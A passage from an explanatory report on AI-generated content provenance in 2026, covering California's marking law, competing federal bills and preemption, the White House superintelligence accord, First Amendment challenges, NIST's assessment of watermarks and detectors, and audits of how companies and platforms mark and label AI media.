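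Anthropic wants courts to interpret preemption "narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority," according to Jung. Under that approach, California would have a good chance of keeping its marking rule. If it lost that rule, its rules for social networks would probably survive because they regulate distribution. Platforms would then have to look for provenance data from 2027, even though developers would no longer have to supply it.

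### A federal mandate without preemption

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounces "any and all efforts" to preempt the states, as Jung reports, but she also wants a federal marking law. On 24 April 2026 she, Democrat Don Beyer and Republican James Moylan reintroduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, according to S&P Global (2026). NIST would have 90 days to set up task forces on technical standards, and the FTC could act against companies that did not comply. The bill also calls for work on standards that help platforms read and display marks, and on ways to label text (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*).

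| Proposal | Duty on makers of generators | Effect on California's provenance law |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft | Let users attach provenance data | No preemption clause in the provenance title; conflicts possible |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | None; NIST writes voluntary standards | Meant to displace the watermarking part for three years |
| Foushee, Beyer and Moylan's bill | Include machine-readable disclosures | Foushee opposes preemption |

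Neither Blackburn's draft nor the Obernolte–Trahan draft had become law by early December 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments on the latter before its formal introduction. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk at the most advanced developers. It therefore seems to omit the larger draft's provenance provisions.

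In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state AI laws, this time in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Late that month, News From The States (2026) judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

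The White House is a further obstacle to a federal mandate. It has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The self-regulation plan that AI executives endorsed in September 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump has adopted for AI. He signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted for their most advanced models:

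1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that staff fix any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the commercial argument for voluntary action, saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

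Neither Mascellino's account of the four layers nor Basu's report mentions provenance, watermarks or labels. Washington returned to voluntary commitments in September 2026, but on a different subject, so the 2023 promise is still the relevant one for provenance. Five of the accord's six signatories had made that promise. xAI, whose Grok chatbot generates images, had not, and the reported terms of the accord do not commit it to anything similar.

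### Whether the state can compel a mark

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a law that compels a particular message as a regulation of content, which courts normally uphold only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Zauderer* (1985) applies a more lenient test to commercial disclosures. Under that test, the state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The outcome of a dispute over provenance marks would depend largely on which test applies.

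Opponents of disclosure can point to California's court defeats over election deepfakes. AB 2839 (2024) allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content and required a prominent label on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's whole screen and obscured the parody. Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He based that ruling on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, so it offers little guidance on compelled speech.

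California has done better in court with AB 2013, its training-data law. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets. California replied to the speech claim, following *Zauderer*, that a summary of training data is factual information about a commercial product. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The final ruling could differ.

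A latent mark has advantages over both. It doesn't depend on the subject of a picture, forbid parody or change the visible image, and the details it carries don't reveal how the model was trained. When the legislature repealed the visible-label option, it also removed the part of its law that most resembled the label in AB 2839.

The mark is open to an objection that a training-data summary isn't, because the summary sits on the company's own website while the mark is embedded in a user's picture, which may be art or political satire rather than an advertisement for the generator. An anonymous satirist might also fear that the company could match the mark's unique identifier to an account, even though California bars the verification tool from revealing personal information. These objections probably won't defeat the rule for generators. The rule for platforms is more vulnerable to challenge,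 because from January 2027 social networks must show provenance information to people viewing someone else's post, and they may argue that the state is dictating how they present speech.

The free-speech argument supports having no mandate much more than it supports a federal one. Congress can displace state law, but the First Amendment binds Congress too, so Foushee's bill would face much the same challenge as California's law. Blackburn's draft would be easier to defend against that challenge because the user decides whether to attach the mark.

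## Whether provenance marking works well enough to require

A court applying the *Zauderer* test would ask whether a marking rule is reasonably related to preventing deception, and a mark that disappears before anyone sees the picture prevents very little. Even if marks are durable, a law is unnecessary if companies already add them. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to show that marks survive ordinary use often enough to be useful, and that companies leave too much content unmarked when marking is voluntary.

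### NIST's 2024 assessment

The fullest federal assessment of the techniques is a survey NIST wrote under Biden's order and published in November 2024. NIST was cautious about all of them, writing that nobody had fully examined how well many of the approaches work and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

An invisible watermark can change an image only so much before people notice. Within that limit, its designer can repeat a short message many times, so that it survives compression and cropping, or store a longer message with fewer copies. A mark that holds only a link, as California allows, needs little space. But NIST warned that when a file's metadata points to an outside web address, someone can track the people who look it up.

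Watermarks work less well against people who try to remove them. NIST reported that researchers had consistently found most current schemes vulnerable to removal. A mathematical proof shows that image watermarks can be reliably removed if the marked image stays close to the pixels of an unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover watermarks that a generator builds in from the start, which may be more secure, though researchers have defeated at least one of them. Most generators also add the watermark in a separate step, so people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out. NIST left open how much the effort involved would deter people with bad intentions.

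Provenance marks can also be forged. In tests on images, forgeries reduced the performance of watermark detectors by around 5–20%, depending on the method. If forgeries became common, people might stop believing genuine marks, and a company could be blamed for abusive images that its system never made. A public detector increases the risk of forgery because forgers can use it to check their work. California requires each provider to offer a free public detection tool, but a provider can keep its detection keys secret and limit how often people use the tool.

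Signed metadata is easy to read if it is still there. NIST's concerns were mostly about privacy, security and cost. A signed record can reveal when and where someone made a picture. An invisible watermark that holds personal data is harder for users to control, because it lasts and they may not know it exists. A camera that works offline has to store its signing key inside the device, where someone might steal it. That risk will matter when California's duty on camera makers begins in 2028. Freelancers and eyewitnesses may have no way to sign their pictures, although news organisations often buy from them. NIST didn't know how much the price of signing certificates would deter people.

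Detection without marks looked too unreliable in 2024 to replace them:

| Medium | Results that NIST reported |
|---|---|
| Images from generators the detector was not trained on | 61–70% accuracy in a 2023 paper, 50–62% in a 2022 paper |
| Video | 62–99% accuracy, depending on the study |
| Audio | From 50% to well above 90% accuracy |
| Text | Little better than chance on short passages; at about 750 words, roughly a 90% chance of rating a random AI text as more likely synthetic than a random human one |

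Guessing would give 50% accuracy on an even mix of real and fake items. Detectors also flagged English text as AI-generated more often when the writer was not a native speaker.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure because it combines two kinds of error. If a social network checks a million genuine photographs with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them, 10,000 real photographs will be labeled fake. Some researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report how many fakes the detector still catches. NIST advised testing detectors on unfamiliar generators and on files that have undergone ordinary compression and resizing. Testing of metadata had hardly begun. The main evaluation of C2PA was the coalition's own study of the harms its standard might cause, and NIST called for quantitative tests of whether such schemes deliver their benefits.

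In research that NIST cited, provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the information was incomplete or flagged as false, people trusted even honest media less than they did with no information at all. This is the survey's most awkward finding for supporters of a mandate. NIST concluded that if the effect is widespread, showing people flawed provenance data could be worse than showing them none.

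NIST did not endorse any product or describe any technique as a comprehensive solution. Its survey excluded regulation, education and market incentives, so it took no position on whether the law should require marks. Both supporters and opponents of a requirement can cite its statements that many techniques work better when adoption is widespread and coordinated, and that international standards could help.

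NIST was more optimistic about watermarks in its April 2024 draft, where it described attacks on the more robust kinds as comparatively difficult. In the final version, it stressed how many schemes researchers had broken. It also dropped copyright from its list of harms and added sections on how people perceive labels and on watermark privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit, had commented that watermarks could expose personal data, and that it was unclear how provenance records fit with a person's right to control or delete data about them. NIST addressed both points, though other commenters may also have raised them. The draft had said that metadata systems should generally let users opt in, and NIST added in the final version that nobody can enforce such a recommendation.

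### Robustness findings from 2025 and 2026

Later checks by journalists confirmed that people can lose metadata without meaning to or noticing. The Decoder, a technology news site, found in 2026 that the credentials on videos from OpenAI's Sora generator survived one ordinary way of saving a file but not another. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed metadata that many platforms rely on. The checks were quick, so they don't show how often metadata disappears in practice.

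People who find no mark may ask a chatbot instead, but chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-generated video. For NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos made with OpenAI's Sora. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78–95% of prompts. In an example that The Decoder reproduced, xAI's Grok treated a fake as genuine and attributed it to "Sora News", a programme that does not exist. These were general-purpose chatbots, so the results are little guide to how well the best purpose-built detectors work.

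Text detectors have improved a great deal since NIST's survey. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages in six genres, with AI text from four leading models. The best commercial detector, Pangram, misclassified almost none of the medium-length and long passages, whether human or AI. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, with human passages by 99 authors. According to The Decoder, the detectors were almost flawless on plain AI text but missed up to one passage in five when the model imitated a particular author's style. Epoch AI tested no other evasion method. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that a simple change to the language model made commercial detectors nearly useless. One of the researchers, Patrick Traynor, warned against using the tools to judge people's work because "people's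 careers are on the line here."

The three results are compatible. Detectors now catch most people who don't try to hide their use of AI, but still miss many who do. Provenance marks have much the same weakness. California's marking requirements don't cover text, and success in detecting AI-written text doesn't show that detectors of fake images have improved as much.

### How much companies mark voluntarily

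The companies that signed the White House commitments scored higher on provenance than on any of their other commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four indicators covered provenance: marking audio, marking visual content, building a tool to recognise the company's own output, and working on a shared technical framework. The average provenance score was 92.2%, compared with 53% for the commitments as a whole.

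The 92.2% average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or visual models, and many of those passed by default. The eight that made such models averaged about 84%. Apple scored zero and 14 companies got full marks, so Stability AI must have scored about 75%, or three of four indicators.

Wang and colleagues scored public statements and did not test any output. A company could therefore earn a point for a watermark that rarely worked, or miss one for a good system it hadn't described. The scores also can't show that companies marked content because they had promised to. Six of the eight companies with audio or visual models sat on C2PA's steering committee and had their own reasons to support its standard.

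Adoption is much lower outside that group. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and only four (8%) had adequate labels for deepfakes. The study came out more than a year before the Californian and European duties took effect, so it is a fair measure of what developers did without a binding deadline. But it counts systems rather than images, so the share of AI images with a watermark could be far higher than 38% if the 19 include the most popular generators.

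### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-generated, and it buried the notice, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*, a summary of the test. One video is too few to give a failure rate, but the maker of the generator was not to blame, because the file was properly marked when the Post uploaded it.

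Indicator ran two larger audits. In the first, in October 2025, it published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. For the second, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

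The March results varied with the generator as well as the platform. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every item from OpenAI's models. Their failures were all with content from Google and Meta. This is good evidence that labelling can work when a generator and a platform are compatible. Because Indicator chose which tools to use and how many items to make with each, its percentages don't measure how much of the AI content in users' feeds is labelled, and the two audits don't establish a trend.

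AI Forensics, a European non-profit, searched TikTok and Instagram and checked whether posts with AI imagery were labeled. About half of those on TikTok were. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was only three posts out of 13. This method covers real posts from many sources, including accounts that mass-produce AI content. But the researchers had to judge for themselves which posts were synthetic, and they couldn't tell whether the generator, the uploader or the platform was responsible for a missing label.

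### The first months of California's law

On 3 August 2026, the day after the law took effect, Becker told reporters that the long preparation period was meant to ensure companies could comply. Neither Google nor Meta responded that day when asked whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

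Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS searched for the detection tools that the law requires. They chose 13 companies whose traffic appeared to exceed the million-user threshold then in force: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. In results published on 12 August, Indicator reported that seven had no dedicated public detection tool that the testers could find. The testers ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every image from that company's own generator.

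Later press reports of missing tools don't necessarily add new evidence. Compliance Week reported on 18 August that tools had yet to appear on several platforms, but it was relaying the same test.

Indicator was right to say only that the seven companies were in "seeming contravention" of the law. Its traffic figures were outside estimates, and a company may have a tool that is hard to find. The test also predates SB 1000, which lets providers rely on third-party tools, so some of the seven may now comply without having built their own. A detector that misses some images doesn't automatically break the law, which requires a tool that helps people assess a file but sets no minimum accuracy.

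Several large companies offer tools. OpenAI says it has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024 and later added them to Sora videos. On 19 May it announced a public verification tool and wider use of SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reported that Meta and TikTok had also introduced detectors in recent months and that Google's SynthID was already available. None of these accounts includes a test of a tool against the statute, so they don't establish that any of the companies complies.

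Midjourney is the most prominent company whose marking itself appears incomplete. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, Tech Times found neither Content Credentials nor a pixel watermark in Midjourney's output when the law took effect. The images may still have carried a simpler kind of metadata from IPTC, since NIST's April 2024 draft listed Midjourney among the companies starting to adopt it. But such metadata normally has no signature of its own and is easy to lose, so it would be unlikely to meet a standard of "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

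No lawsuit or penalty under the act seems to have become public by early December 2026, though an unannounced investigation could be under way. Prosecutors also had good reason to wait in August and September, because SB 1000 was about to rewrite the act's duties and cancel some of the liability.

### A mandate, a delay or a common standard first

Supporters of a mandate can point to the timing. OpenAI announced its verification tool less than three months before the deadline, Meta and TikTok introduced theirs around the deadline, and Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the Californian and European laws took effect. Before the laws took effect, most of the 50 image generators in the 2025 study had no adequate watermark. The deadlines very likely had some effect, but because the two laws started on the same day, nobody can tell how much of the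 response was due to California.

Those who prefer voluntary action can reply that OpenAI was marking images in 2024, long before any law required it, and that tech companies had attached billions of machine-readable tags by March 2026. They can add that seven of the tools California requires are still missing and several others are unreliable. Their best argument for delay is NIST's warning about flawed provenance data, since partial marking may lead people to doubt honest pictures or trust unmarked fakes.

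The lack of a watermark that nobody can remove is a poor reason to delay a mandate, however. The mathematical proof rules one out for a large class of designs, and people will still be able to run open models without marks. A mandate is therefore worthwhile only if it does enough good even though determined deceivers can avoid the marks. Its benefit would come from the much larger number of people who share AI content without trying to hide its origin.

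Delay makes more sense for small developers, because SB 1000 gave hobbyists no time to prepare. The largest companies had almost two years, and more than half of those tested still had no tool that Indicator could find.

The industry already has a common metadata standard from C2PA, a group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Yet most of the platforms in the Post's test showed viewers no provenance information. The Post observed that the system is voluntary and "effectively useless" if platforms don't implement it. Invisible watermarks have no comparable shared standard, and each one generally needs its own detector. The evidence therefore supports requiring generators to attach standard metadata, and platforms to preserve and display it, more than it supports requiring any particular watermark.

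California's platform duties begin on 1 January 2027. If Indicator repeats its March audit after that date and Instagram's figure has risen well above 14%, that would be the best evidence yet that a legal duty works where the companies' promises did not.
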